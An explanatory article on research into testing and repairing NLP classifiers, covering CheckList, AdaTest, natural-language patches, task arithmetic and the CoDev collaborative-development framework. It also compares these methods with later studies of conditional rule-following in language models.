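# Marco Tulio Ribeiro's work on fixing model bugs with natural language patches and collaborative development

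## What is a model bug, and why is it hard to fix?

Marco Tulio Ribeiro is a machine learning researcher who studies how people can test, understand and correct language models. He co-wrote two papers on correcting a model after training. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for developers to correct a model by writing sentences such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) introduces CoDev, a framework in which several people each teach the same model something new without undoing what the others taught. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Both teams started from the observation that the standard ways of fixing a model's mistakes often add new ones.

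Shikhar Murty of Stanford University is first author of the patches paper and did part of the work at Microsoft Research, where Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg then worked. Fereshte Khani of Microsoft is first author of the CoDev paper, and Ribeiro is the only other author. The NeurIPS conference published the final version in late 2023 as *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*. Ribeiro had moved to Google DeepMind by then, but according to a footnote he did the work at Microsoft. He appears to have since returned to Microsoft. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), his newest paper in the bibliography dblp, lists Microsoft AI as the only affiliation, and he is one of the six authors who share equal credit.

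### Average accuracy and what it hides

A text classifier assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list. For example, a sentiment classifier labels a restaurant review positive or negative, and a duplicate-question classifier labels a pair of questions as duplicates or not. Developers usually build a classifier by taking a model that has already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text and training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for the task. This further training, called finetuning, adjusts the model's weights (the millions of numbers that determine its output) until its predictions match the labels.

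To judge a model, developers set aside some labelled examples and measure the share it gets right. This average can hide serious failures. If half a percent of the test questions contain a certain kind of comparison and the model gets all of them wrong, its accuracy drops by only half a point, which is easy to miss. A group of test examples that share a feature, like these comparisons, is called a slice. Ribeiro and his co-authors use "bug" to mean a systematic error, where the model fails on a whole kind of input rather than on one stray example. Murty and colleagues include any behaviour that conflicts with the true answer or with what users want, so a breach of company policy can also be a bug.

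A second problem is that test data usually come from the same source as the training data and share their biases, so accuracy can overstate how well a model will do in real use. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Beyond Accuracy* and proposed CheckList, a method that borrows behavioural testing from software engineering. Behavioural tests check what a program does with given inputs, without looking at how it works inside. In CheckList, the user fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. The simplest type resembles a programmer's unit test and uses a template to generate many short sentences with known labels. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the city named in a tweet to an airline, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional test makes a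 change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

CheckList found failures in commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Each got at least 90% of cases wrong when the end of a sentence negated what came before, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

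The figures for duplicate questions are worse. Khani and Ribeiro used RoBERTa-Large, a pretrained language model, finetuned on question pairs from the website Quora. The model reached 92.2% accuracy. They then chose the six CheckList tests with the highest failure rates and listed the model's accuracy on each.

| What the pair tests | Example | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | become "more vocal" / "more outspoken" | duplicate | 61% |
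| More of X is less of its opposite | become "more optimistic" / "less pessimistic" | duplicate | 0% |
| X is the negation of its opposite | "a positive person" / "a person who is not negative" | duplicate | 14% |
| Order does not matter | Are tigers heavier than insects? / What is heavier, insects or tigers? | duplicate | 0% |
| Active and passive | Does Anna love Benjamin? / Is Benjamin loved by Anna? | duplicate | 1.4% |
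| A modifier changes the question | "a photographer" / "an accredited photographer" | not duplicate | 22% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on any row, while a score of 0% means that the model gave the same wrong answer to every pair. The model fails to recognize duplicate questions in the first five rows but labels different questions as duplicates in the last. Making it more likely to answer "duplicate" overall would therefore help with some of these bugs and make another worse.

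There is some doubt about which model produced the numbers. Five of the six accuracies equal, after rounding, 100 minus the failure rates that Ribeiro and colleagues had published three years earlier for RoBERTa-base, a smaller model with 91.3% accuracy on the same task. Khani and Ribeiro may have reused those results. RoBERTa-base also had the optimistic/pessimistic bug, failing on 100% of such pairs, so there is a gap between average accuracy and accuracy on a slice whichever model produced the numbers.

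### From finding bugs to fixing them

CheckList finds a bug only if somebody thinks to test for it. According to the abstract of Ribeiro's NLP Summit talk, *Adaptive Testing of NLP models*, the biggest barriers to using CheckList are the human effort and creativity it requires. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) used a large language model, GPT-3, to come up with tests. A user of their tool, AdaTest, starts with a handful of tests on a topic. AdaTest puts several of them into a prompt for GPT-3 and typically collects 25 to 150 new candidates. It runs these through the classifier under test and shows the user the most likely failures first. The user keeps the valid tests and discards the rest. The next prompt draws on the tests the user kept, so the suggestions gradually move towards inputs that the classifier handles badly.

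Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Another 24 people, with no technical background, tested a filter for toxic comments and found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a tool that left them to invent every test themselves. This second group always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of their gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg randomised the order for the first group. AdaTest still needs a person to supply the first tests and the topics. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues later tried to ease this limit in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023).

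AdaTest also moved Ribeiro's work from testing to repair. A test consists of an input and the behaviour the user expects, so it is "effectively a form of labeled data", as Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* put it. Finetuning needs labelled data, so Ribeiro and Lundberg added a second loop, in which the user finetunes the classifier on the tests it failed and then tests it again.

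The second round of testing was essential. In one case, a sentiment classifier had labelled neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", as negative. After finetuning on the corrected examples, it labelled them neutral, but it often labelled strong opinions on the subject neutral too, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban". The classifier had learned a shortcut, a superficial rule that fits the training examples but isn't the intended one, in this case roughly that anything about immigration is neutral. A fix can also be too narrow. Ribeiro and Lundberg warn that a model may handle the topics a user has corrected and still fail on a similar sentence such as "I have a work visa". They reported that repeated rounds of testing and finetuning removed the bugs without leaving new ones, but the CoDev experiments later called this result into question.

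### Three kinds of repair

Murty and colleagues use the word "bomb" in restaurant reviews to explain the problem with the usual fixes. "The tacos were the bomb" is praise, "The chef bombed" is a complaint, and "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant" is unrelated to the cooking. Suppose a classifier does not know the slang and misclassifies the sentence about the tacos.

The quickest repair is a text-matching rule, or regex (short for regular expression), that might replace "bomb" with "good" before the text reaches the classifier. Because the rule ignores meaning, it also replaces the word in sentences about real bombs. Murty and colleagues tested such rules on a slice of Yelp reviews containing any of six slang terms, including "bomb" and "dope", and on a control set that used the same terms in their ordinary sense. The unrepaired classifier scored 89.1% on the slang slice and 100%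 on the control set. With the rules, its score rose to 91.9% on the slang slice but fell to 88.1% on the control set, which means the rules caused errors in about one in eight of the ordinary sentences.

A developer could write exceptions, but a list of strings can't capture some conditions. "Food", for example, covers tacos, pizza and every other dish a reviewer might name. Even a simple condition can match the wrong reviews. A rule that treats one-star reviews as negative also matched one from a customer who deducted one star for the service and found everything else excellent.

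The other common repair is finetuning on new examples. If most of them use "bomb" as slang, the rule "bomb means good" fits them as well as the intended rule does. Murty and colleagues also tried this repair, and sixteen labelled reviews were enough for the classifier to match their patched model on the slang slice. But accuracy on the control set fell significantly as they added examples, and it varied widely from run to run. Testing on the slang slice alone would have missed this drop and made the bug look fixed.

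The right additional data can close the gap. A few reviews mentioning real bombs would rule out the shortcut. But to supply them, the developer has to foresee the misreading, which is the hard part for most bugs. The two papers address this problem differently. A natural language patch states when a correction applies, so the model uses it only where that condition seems to hold. CoDev searches for the missing examples by using a second, small model to find inputs where the intended behavior is still unclear, then asks a person to label them.

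Ribeiro also worked on a third kind of repair, which changes the weights directly. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) finetune a model on a task and subtract the old weights from the new to get a task vector, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. Adding this vector to a model, scaled by a number $\lambda$, strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. They finetuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. This cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss in how well the model predicted ordinary text. Adding the vectors of eight image-recognition tasks gave a single model with 91.2% of the accuracy of eight specialised ones. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) still describes parity with the specialised models as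 an ideal. A task vector also comes from finetuning, so in the taco example, a vector made from one-sided examples of "bomb" would presumably carry the same shortcut.

### How much training a repair still needs

Researchers often recommend such methods as ways to avoid retraining. *Bus-Conditioned Zero-Shot Trajectory Generation via Task Arithmetic* (2026), for instance, describes task arithmetic as editing "without costly retraining". Methods described this way require quite different amounts of work. Task arithmetic still requires finetuning a model once for every vector, and only the later adding and subtracting needs no training.

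A patchable classifier needs one training stage beyond the usual finetuning. In that stage, Murty and colleagues train it on artificial examples generated from templates until it can judge whether a patch applies and what follows if it does. A developer can then add, reword or delete patches without further training. In controlled tests, the model correctly applied patches that were very different from those in its training. But Murty and colleagues expected poor results on entirely new types of patches, such as those that require counting. A developer who wanted those would probably have to write new templates and repeat the stage.

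In CoDev, by contrast, Khani and Ribeiro finetune both the main model and the small one after each round of labelling. To keep the user's wait short, they start from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. The original training data are often too large to go through every time, so they use only the examples on which the current model's predictions differ most from the original model's.

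## How does a natural language patch work, and what did it fix?

A natural language patch has the form "If (condition), then (consequence)". Murty and colleagues use two types. An override patch sets the label directly, as in "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative". A feature-based patch supplies a fact but leaves the label open, as in "If food is described as bomb, then food is good", because a reviewer can love the food and still give the restaurant a negative review for its service.

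### How a patch changes a prediction

Three parts of the patched model work on each text $x$. The original classifier computes its usual probabilities for the labels, $f(x)$. The gating head estimates the probability $g(x,c)$ that the patch's condition $c$ holds for the text. The interpreter head makes a new prediction, $I(x,q)$, from the text and the patch's consequence $q$. The final result is an average of the new prediction and the original one, weighted by the gate:

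$$\text{Fix}(x) = g(x,c)\cdot I(x,q) + [1 - g(x,c)]\cdot f(x)$$

As a made-up example, suppose the original classifier gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 0.2 probability of being positive. The gating head gives a 0.9 probability that the patch's condition holds, and the interpreter head, given the hint that the food is good, gives a 0.95 probability of positive. The combined probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875, so the label changes from negative to positive. For a sentence about a real bomb, the gating head might output only 0.02. Even if the interpreter head output 0.9, an original prediction of 0.1 would rise only to 0.116, and the label would stay negative.

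Override patches need no interpreter head because the consequence already names the label, so the $I(x,q)$ term in the formula gives that label a probability of 1.

A developer usually has a library of patches. The gating head scores every patch's condition, and the model applies only the patch with the highest score, even if other conditions also hold. If the highest score is close to zero, the formula returns almost exactly the original prediction, so in principle a patch should not harm predictions on texts it doesn't concern.

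### Training a model to use patches

Murty and colleagues built their system on T5-large, a pretrained language model. The gating head and the interpreter head share one encoder, the part of the network that turns text into an internal representation, and each has its own decoder to produce an output. The gating head takes the patch's condition followed by the input text, and the interpreter head takes the patch's consequence followed by the same text.

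Murty and colleagues used SST2, a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews, for the ordinary finetuning on sentiment. They also tried relation extraction, in which the model judges from a passage whether two people are married.

The patch training that follows uses data generated from templates. A template such as "The [aspect] at the restaurant was [adjective]" produces artificial sentences about food, service or ambience, and other templates produce patches to go with them. A program works out which patches apply to which sentences. The gating head learns to give a higher score to a condition that holds for a sentence than to randomly drawn conditions that don't. The interpreter head learns to predict the label from the sentence and the consequence. The model also continues training on the original task so that it doesn't forget it. Murty and colleagues trained separate models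 for override and feature-based patches, so their experiments never mix the two types in one library.

Training on artificial data can also teach the model shortcuts. If "yummy" always appears in positive examples, the model can learn that the word is positive and never use the patch that explains it. Murty and colleagues therefore replaced such words with invented ones, like "wug" and "zubin", and changed their meanings from example to example. "Zubin" food may be good in one example and bad in the next, so the model needs the patch to tell which. The model could also ignore the sentence and answer "positive" whenever the patch contains "good". To prevent this, the researchers arranged the data so that the label can't be predicted from the patch's consequence alone, and the model has to use both the patch and the sentence. When they left out the invented words, accuracy on tests of feature-based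 patches fell from 70.6% to 55.6%.

### What the patches fixed

The experiments compare the patched model with four alternatives: the original classifier, the same classifier after patch training but with no patches, text-matching rules, and prompting. The second isolates the effect of the extra artificial data. Prompting here means putting the patch's text in front of the input and running the original classifier on the combined text.

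The controlled tests, built with CheckList, use short sentences for which the right behaviour is clear. With the patch "If food is described as weird, then label is negative", the prediction for "The pizza at the restaurant was weird" should become negative, while those for "The waiter was weird" and "The tacos were not weird" should stay the same. On sentiment, the patched model scored 100% whether or not the patches applied. Prompting scored 68.7% on override patches that applied, and it changed more than a third of the predictions that should have stayed the same. The rules changed nothing, because the string "food" does not match "pizza".

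However, these sentences closely resemble the training templates, and the result for relation extraction was much weaker. The patches there supplied missing inferences, for example that a person who gives another a ring is engaged to them. The patched model got 47.2% right, compared with 45.8% for rules. The original classifier got only 14.5% right, but patch training had already raised this to 35.8% without any patches.

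The 70.6% figure is also inconsistent with the main results. Murty and colleagues say it comes from the same feature-patch tests, yet it includes 67.8% for the consequence "food is good", where the main results report 100% on sentiment. They do not explain the difference. The drop without invented words is probably real, but the absolute scores are hard to interpret.

Tests on real text give a better idea of how useful patches are. The table shows accuracy in percent, except in the last row, which shows F1. F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

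| Test data | Original | Patch training only | Rules | Prompting | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews whose food and service sentiment differ | 52.1 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 79.6 |
| Yelp-Stars (reviews containing "star") | 93.1 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| Yelp-Colloquial (reviews with slang terms) | 89.1 | 88.6 | 91.9 | 85.2 | 93.2 |
| Control set for Yelp-Colloquial | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.1 | 70.1 | 100.0 |
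| Clothing reviews | 89.6 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 90.1 |
| Spouse-FewRel (F1) | 65.5 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 72.9 |

The largest gain, in the first row, measures how often the model followed the patch, not how often it was correct. Murty and colleagues labelled the sentiment about food and about service separately in a sample of Yelp reviews, then wrote patches such as "If food is good, then label is positive". They counted a prediction as right if it matched the label the patch specified. When the sentiments about food and service differed, the patched model followed the patch about four times in five. When the patch did not apply, 99.4% of predictions stayed the same. This is good evidence that a sentence can steer the model by an abstract condition, though the developer has to decide whether food should determine the label.

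The gains in accuracy are smaller. On Yelp-Stars, the gain was 1.4 points, or about 44 of 3,172 reviews, and roughly a third of that came from patch training alone, with no patches applied. On the clothing reviews, the patched model beat simple rules by a tenth of a point, or about three of 2,919 reviews. Rules do well there because one of the two patches concerns the word "boxy", which a text search finds easily.

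The strongest evidence for the patches comes from Yelp-Colloquial. They corrected a net total of about 73 of 1,784 reviews, and the model still handled the same words correctly when they were used in their ordinary sense. But its perfect score on that control set comes from only 67 examples, and a model with a true error rate of 3% would get all 67 right about one time in eight.

For Spouse-FewRel, Murty and colleagues drew 8,400 examples from a different source than the training data. The classifier often confused having a child with someone and being someone's child, and it did not count widows as having been married. Patch training alone lowered F1 to 61.4, but adding seven override patches raised it to 7.4 points above the original model's score.

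### The comparison with finetuning

To find out how many labelled examples it takes to match a patch, Murty and colleagues finetuned the original classifier on between 2 and 128 examples from three of these datasets, repeating each run five times. Finetuning needed over 100 examples to match the patches on Yelp-Stars and Spouse-FewRel. On Yelp-Colloquial it needed 16, but performance on the control set fell.

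The comparison leaves out the work of finding the errors. Murty and colleagues wrote the Yelp patches after inspecting 10 to 20 mistakes on each slice, and the Spouse patches after inspecting 20. The patch-trained model gets 6.4% of Yelp-Stars reviews wrong, so someone reading reviews at random would have to check roughly 150 to 300 of them to find 10 to 20 mistakes. That is more than the number of labelled examples the patches are supposed to save. User complaints might reveal the same errors without this extra checking, in which case the patches would save work.

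Murty and colleagues also took the mistakes they inspected from the same datasets they used to measure the improvement. Twenty examples among thousands can't raise a score much by themselves, but a patch writer can learn from them which patches will help on that particular data. Testing on a fresh sample, set aside until the patches were final, would have been stricter, as would having other people write the patches. The researchers wrote all the patches themselves, knowing which templates the model had seen in training, and did not study how well an outside developer would do.

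### When the gate is wrong

The Spouse results also show that the gating head can be unreliable. Murty and colleagues state that each of the seven patches lowers performance when used alone, but in their figures "If $p_1$ and $p_2$ have a son, then label is positive" scored 66.8 by itself, above the original model's 65.5. The patches about widows (63.6) and a daughter in common (61.9) also beat the patch-trained model without patches. The two worst patches, both about someone being a daughter, lowered F1 to about 50.

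Murty and colleagues explain that the gate scored many conditions too high when they did not hold, but often ranked them correctly. A patch used alone was therefore applied to the wrong texts. With all seven patches in the library, a better-fitting one often scored highest and was applied instead.

They then checked by hand the cases in which patching changed a prediction. The chosen patch applied in only 42.9% of them. It applied in 72.3% of the changes that made the prediction correct, so more than a quarter of the successful repairs came from a patch whose condition was false. The widow patch applied in 10.9% of the changes attributed to it and in 19.6% of those that made the prediction correct, the lowest such share among patches that corrected any predictions. Since the model blends predictions, an imperfect gate can still help. But these figures weaken the claim that developers can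 edit patches as they edit software. If one patch works properly only because another scores higher than it on the wrong texts, removing the second may break the first.

Murty and colleagues name two limits besides the need for templates that anticipate each type of patch. The gating head has to run once per patch, so the computation for each prediction grows in proportion to the number of patches. The model also uses only one patch at a time, so it cannot combine "caviar is a kind of food" with a second patch about what overpowering caviar means.

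### Can current models follow patches from the prompt?

Ribeiro and his coauthors suggested that larger models might one day follow patches placed directly in the prompt. They tried this informally with GPT-3, then among the largest models available, and it had the same trouble as T5-large. If current models can do it, a developer could write the patches into the instructions and skip the special training.

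In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three small open models one simple rule, "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", along with eight worked examples. The models followed it with 93% to 100% accuracy in six languages. The researchers also copied internal activations from one run into another and found that the models test the condition in a separable step, but found no reusable mechanism for choosing the answer. The separable test loosely resembles the gating head, though it wasn't deliberately built into the models.

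Models have more trouble with longer prompts. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collects 707 instructions from 50 real applications, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. GPT-4o met 58.0% of the plainly stated requirements but only 35.1% of the conditional ones. Qi and colleagues then took conditional requirements that four models had failed and restated them without the condition. The models now succeeded in over 30% of cases, which suggests that they had misjudged whether the condition held. The benchmark doesn't score requirements whose conditions are false, so it can't measure how often a model applies a rule it should have ignored.

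Newer models are much better at acting when a condition holds, but often worse at holding back when it does not. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model warns the user when a later event makes an earlier remark important, such as a cello left in the boot of a taxi. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting gave the warning in 98.2% of cases that called for one, but correctly stayed silent in only 43.9% of cases where the problem had already been resolved. In the part of the benchmark closest to patches, the user states a rule, such as an if-then policy. There GPT-4.1 spoke up in 96% to 99% of cases where the rule applied, and wrongly did so in about 22% of cases where it did not.

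The same tendency appears with stored preferences. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked models to write formal messages, for example to a tax official, for users who liked jokes or emojis. GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have left out, Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied 53% and Gemini 3 Pro 86%. Adding an instruction to use preferences only where appropriate cut these rates to 22%, 14% and 13%, and lowered the rate of correctly applied preferences by at most four percentage points.

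A patch states when it applies, so a model should find it easier to apply correctly than a preference for jokes, which leaves the model to infer when a joke fits. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), models had to judge whether a documented professional exception to a rule applied. They missed the exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and wrongly invoked one in 1.3%. A few clearly written patches in a current model's prompt may therefore work well.

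A large library of patches may be harder for a model to follow. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on writing a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, most of them about words to include or avoid. Kutomanov (2026), reviewing that study in *Instruction Capacity*, reports that hardly any essay satisfied every rule once there were 80. Kutomanov also tested GPT-4o mini on rules that each replace one word with another, and estimated that it could follow 37 or 38 of them at 95% accuracy. Nearly every rule applied at once in both experiments. Only a few patches in a library would apply to any one text, but the model would have to identify them.

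*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) supports making that selection a separate step. When asked only whether a stored preference suited the situation, Gemma-4-31B rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones in the BenchPreS data. When it wrote the message directly, those same preferences showed up strongly, with an average leakage score of 9.44 out of 10. Having models decide first and then write, within one reply, reduced leakage in every setting but often made the decisions worse. The smaller Ministral-3-8B went from rejecting 84% of unsuitable preferences to 19%. Merely mentioning in the prompt that an answer would follow made the models more likely to apply the preference.

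*RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the closest modern counterpart to the patching experiments, also supports judging each rule separately. In it, a language model classifies texts using up to ten rules written in ordinary language. The model considers one rule at a time and may answer that the rule doesn't apply. A simple statistical formula then combines the answers, which avoids the one-patch limit. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this method beat putting all the rules into one prompt on each of six tasks, by 0.1 to 5.2 points. Part of the advantage may come from the formula's weights, which Yang and colleagues fitted to labelled data. Adding the weights to the prompt did not reliably help.

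Separate gating is therefore still useful, at least where there are many patches or where applying one wrongly does damage. The specially trained head and its templates look less necessary, since a general model can judge many conditions when asked about nothing else. A commercial framework for customer service agents already works this way. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) describes how the framework has a language model score each "When X, Then Y" guideline from 1 to 10 and passes on only those that score 6 or more. It also tracks whether a guideline has already been applied, so that a customer ordering pizza hears about the two-for-one offer only once. Karov and colleagues work for the company that makes the framework, and they did not test it without the filter.

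Checking every patch still takes time. Murty and colleagues proposed using text similarity to shortlist patches for the gate, which could save time, but the gate would still be needed. *PairPref* (2026) pairs situations where a preference applies with similar ones where it does not, and a relevance filter let through both situations in 98.6% of the pairs. As a next experiment, it proposes comparing a model that receives only relevant instructions with one that first decides, separately, whether each instruction applies. Patching still lacks a similar experiment.

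## How does CoDev teach a model one concept without breaking others?

CoDev corrects a model through labelled examples. Unlike a natural language patch, these don't state where the correction applies, so CoDev has to find that out. The user teaches the model a concept, which Khani and Ribeiro define as a set of inputs together with the behaviour the user wants on them. Their main example is "religion does not connote sentiment", under which a sentiment classifier should label "I'm Muslim" neutral.

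Finetuning the classifier on neutral sentences about religion, the obvious way to teach this, can break other concepts. Those sentences also fit a simpler rule, that anything containing a religious word is neutral. A classifier that learns this rule will label "I love Islam" neutral, which violates the concept that loving something is positive. Khani and Ribeiro call such damage interference, and it can affect the original task as well as other users' concepts.

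Language models that generate text have the same problem. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes an experiment in which finetuning a model on outdated bird names made it behave more broadly as if it belonged to the 19th century. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) traces some of the damage to parts of the network that two tasks share. Freezing those parts while finetuning on one task improved performance on the other by 2% to 84% in every combination tried.

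The NeurIPS version of Khani and Ribeiro's paper renames the framework CoAlign, but Microsoft still lists the paper under its older title and the name CoDev.

### The goal and the loop

Suppose $k$ users each bring one concept. The aim is a single model $\hat f$ with the lowest average error over the original data and all $k$ concepts:

$$\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_i}\left[\hat f(x)\neq f(x)\right]$$

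Here $f(x)$ is the right label for the input $x$, $P_0$ is the distribution of the original data, and $P_1$ to $P_k$ are the distributions of inputs within the concepts. Every term has the same weight, so with nine concepts the original task counts for a tenth of the total, even if it makes up nearly all of the model's real use. The formula also assumes that each input has one right label, so it can't account for users who want different labels for the same sentence.

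Nobody can list every sentence in a concept. Khani and Ribeiro assume only that a user can supply a few examples, recognise whether a new sentence belongs to the concept, and label it. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The user writes a few labelled sentences, such as "I'm Muslim" and "I pray in mosque", both neutral.
2. CoDev trains a small local model on these sentences alone. The global model is the main classifier, which has already learned the original data and any earlier concepts.
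3. CoDev puts some of the user's sentences into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes similar ones. The further apart the two models' outputs on a sentence, the more likely CoDev is to put it in the prompt, which steers GPT-3 towards inputs where they disagree.
4. CoDev picks a batch of the new sentences, again favouring large disagreements. The user rejects any that fall outside the concept and labels the rest.
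5. After several batches, CoDev updates both models with the new labels. It then starts again from step 3, and stops when a full round adds nothing to the user's data.

Slides by Khani and Ribeiro illustrate the fourth step with sentences like these:

| New sentence | Global model | Local model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was Muslim | negative | neutral | The user's label corrects the global model |
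| I love Muslims | positive | neutral | The user's label corrects the local model |
| I fast in Ramadan | neutral | neutral | No disagreement, so usually no label |

With fewer examples in the prompt, GPT-3 explores more widely but strays from the concept more often, so the user has to reject more of what it writes.

### Why label disagreements?

If each sentence has one right label, two models that disagree can't both be right, so the user's label always corrects at least one of them. Labelling random sentences is less efficient, because if the global model already labels 95% of a concept's sentences correctly, the user would have to label about 20 to find one error.

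This works only if the local model becomes a decent guide after a few labels. Khani and Ribeiro expect it to because a complicated function often looks simple within a small region, much as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. The local model has only one concept to learn. AdaTest relied on GPT-3's guesses at the labels. According to Khani and Ribeiro's slides, those guesses were noisy and did not improve as the user added data.

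Two models can also agree and both be wrong. If both have learned that religious words mean neutral, both will label "I love Islam" neutral and the search will miss it. This is a risk because, after the first update, both models have learned from the same user's examples. Even separately built models often share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random.

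CoDev therefore sometimes shows the user sentences on which the models agree, and does so less often as the local model becomes more reliable. Concepts taught by other users can also reveal a model's shortcuts. Khani and Ribeiro imagine a world in which only bananas are yellow. A model there could recognise bananas by colour alone, and this would stay hidden until another user taught the model about corn.

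The loop also can't correct errors in parts of the concept that GPT-3 never reaches. Khani and Ribeiro treat generation as a random walk, in which each new sentence is a step away from those in the prompt. They require that GPT-3 have a nonzero chance of getting from any sentence in the concept to any other through a series of these steps. If GPT-3 started from sentences about Islam and never produced one about Hinduism, the loop could end without testing that part of the concept.

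Even a connected concept may take a very long time to cover. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes how language models that write examples in many separate batches keep repeating their most probable outputs. CoDev's changing prompts should reduce this repetition. But when disagreements stop appearing, the user can't easily tell whether the model has learned the concept or GPT-3 has stopped producing new kinds of sentence. Replacing GPT-3 with a newer chat model might not help. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) cites evidence that training on human preferences makes outputs more stereotyped, because annotators favour familiar text.

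### Rechecking earlier concepts

In another example from the slides, one user teaches the model that nationality is neutral, and the model labels "A poet from Iran" neutral. A second user then teaches it that great things about Iran are positive, with examples such as "I love Persian carpets" and "Iranians are hospitable". After that, the model labels "A poet from Iran" positive.

CoDev keeps each user's local model to catch this. After every new concept, it reruns the loop for all the earlier ones and compares their local models with the updated global model. The local model for nationality still labels the poet neutral, so CoDev finds a disagreement and asks for a label. If it finds no new disagreement, nobody has to do anything. CoDev protects the original task the same way, using the original classifier as the local model.

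Khani and Ribeiro compare this to regression testing, in which programmers rerun old tests after each change to check that existing features still work. An ordinary regression test has a fixed input and a known answer, whereas a local model can check sentences that nobody wrote in advance but may be wrong about them, so a person still has to decide.

Adding a tenth concept means rechecking the other nine, and building up ten concepts one at a time takes 45 rechecks, though many may need no labels. The paper is not entirely clear about who supplies the labels. In the main text, the newcomer is responsible for not breaking other people's concepts, but in an appendix figure caption, CoDev asks the earlier user. Asking the earlier user seems safer, since they know what the concept was supposed to cover.

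More recent tools look for similar damage without local models. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) compares successive versions of a text classifier on a fixed set of altered inputs. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but among inputs that both versions classified correctly, the share that passed a test with added spaces fell from 69% to 45%. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) have one language model describe how another's answers differ before and after an intervention, then test the description on new prompts. This method doesn't require choosing the kinds of change to look for in advance. Both tools leave the repair to the developer, whereas in CoDev the label that settles a disagreement also becomes training data.

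### A worked example with three numbers

Khani and Ribeiro also analyse the method for linear models, which are simple enough to work through by hand. In their example, each input is a list of three numbers, and the model makes a prediction by multiplying each number by its own weight and adding the results. If several sets of weights fit the training data, the model uses the set with the smallest sum of squares.

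The concept contains inputs whose first two numbers are equal. The user labels $[1,1,0]$ as 2. Any weights whose first two entries add up to 2 would fit this label. The local model uses the smallest such weights, which are $[1,1,0]$.

The original data contain the point $[0,1,1]$, also with the label 2. Training the global model on both points gives the weights $[\tfrac{2}{3},\tfrac{4}{3},\tfrac{2}{3}]$. The two models agree on the user's example, but on $[0,0,1]$, which also belongs to the concept, the local model predicts 0 and the global model predicts $\tfrac{2}{3}$. Fitting the original point raised the third weight above zero, and the user's only example did not constrain that weight because its third number was 0.

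If the user labels $[0,0,1]$ as 0, the global model becomes $[0,2,0]$. Both models now predict $2a$ for any input $[a,a,b]$ in the concept. They still differ outside it, but the local model is only meant to be right within its concept. On $[1,0,0]$, for example, the local model predicts 1 and the global model predicts 0. If the user had labeled $[0,0,1]$ as 1 instead, both models would have been wrong about it and would have become $[1,1,1]$.

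Proposition 1 limits how many such disagreements can arise while the global model learns a concept. It assumes linear data without noise, more input features than training examples, and models with the smallest weights that fit the training data perfectly. It also assumes that the local model is already correct, meaning that the directions in which the user's examples don't vary have no effect on the label within the concept. The limit is then the number of independent unseen directions that partly overlap with the original data. Unseen directions cause no disagreement if they are at right angles to the original data or already covered by it. In the example, only $[0,0,1]$ counts, and one label was enough.

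The number of labels therefore depends on the overlap, so a large concept may need only a few. If the original data vary in only ten independent directions, the limit is ten labels, even for a concept with a thousand unseen directions. Proposition 2 extends the limit to several concepts, where correcting one can disturb another. The total is still finite, so under these assumptions the rechecking must eventually end. However, neural networks are not linear, and Khani and Ribeiro describe their theory as limited and intended to give initial insights.

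### Is it worth repairing a whole group of failures?

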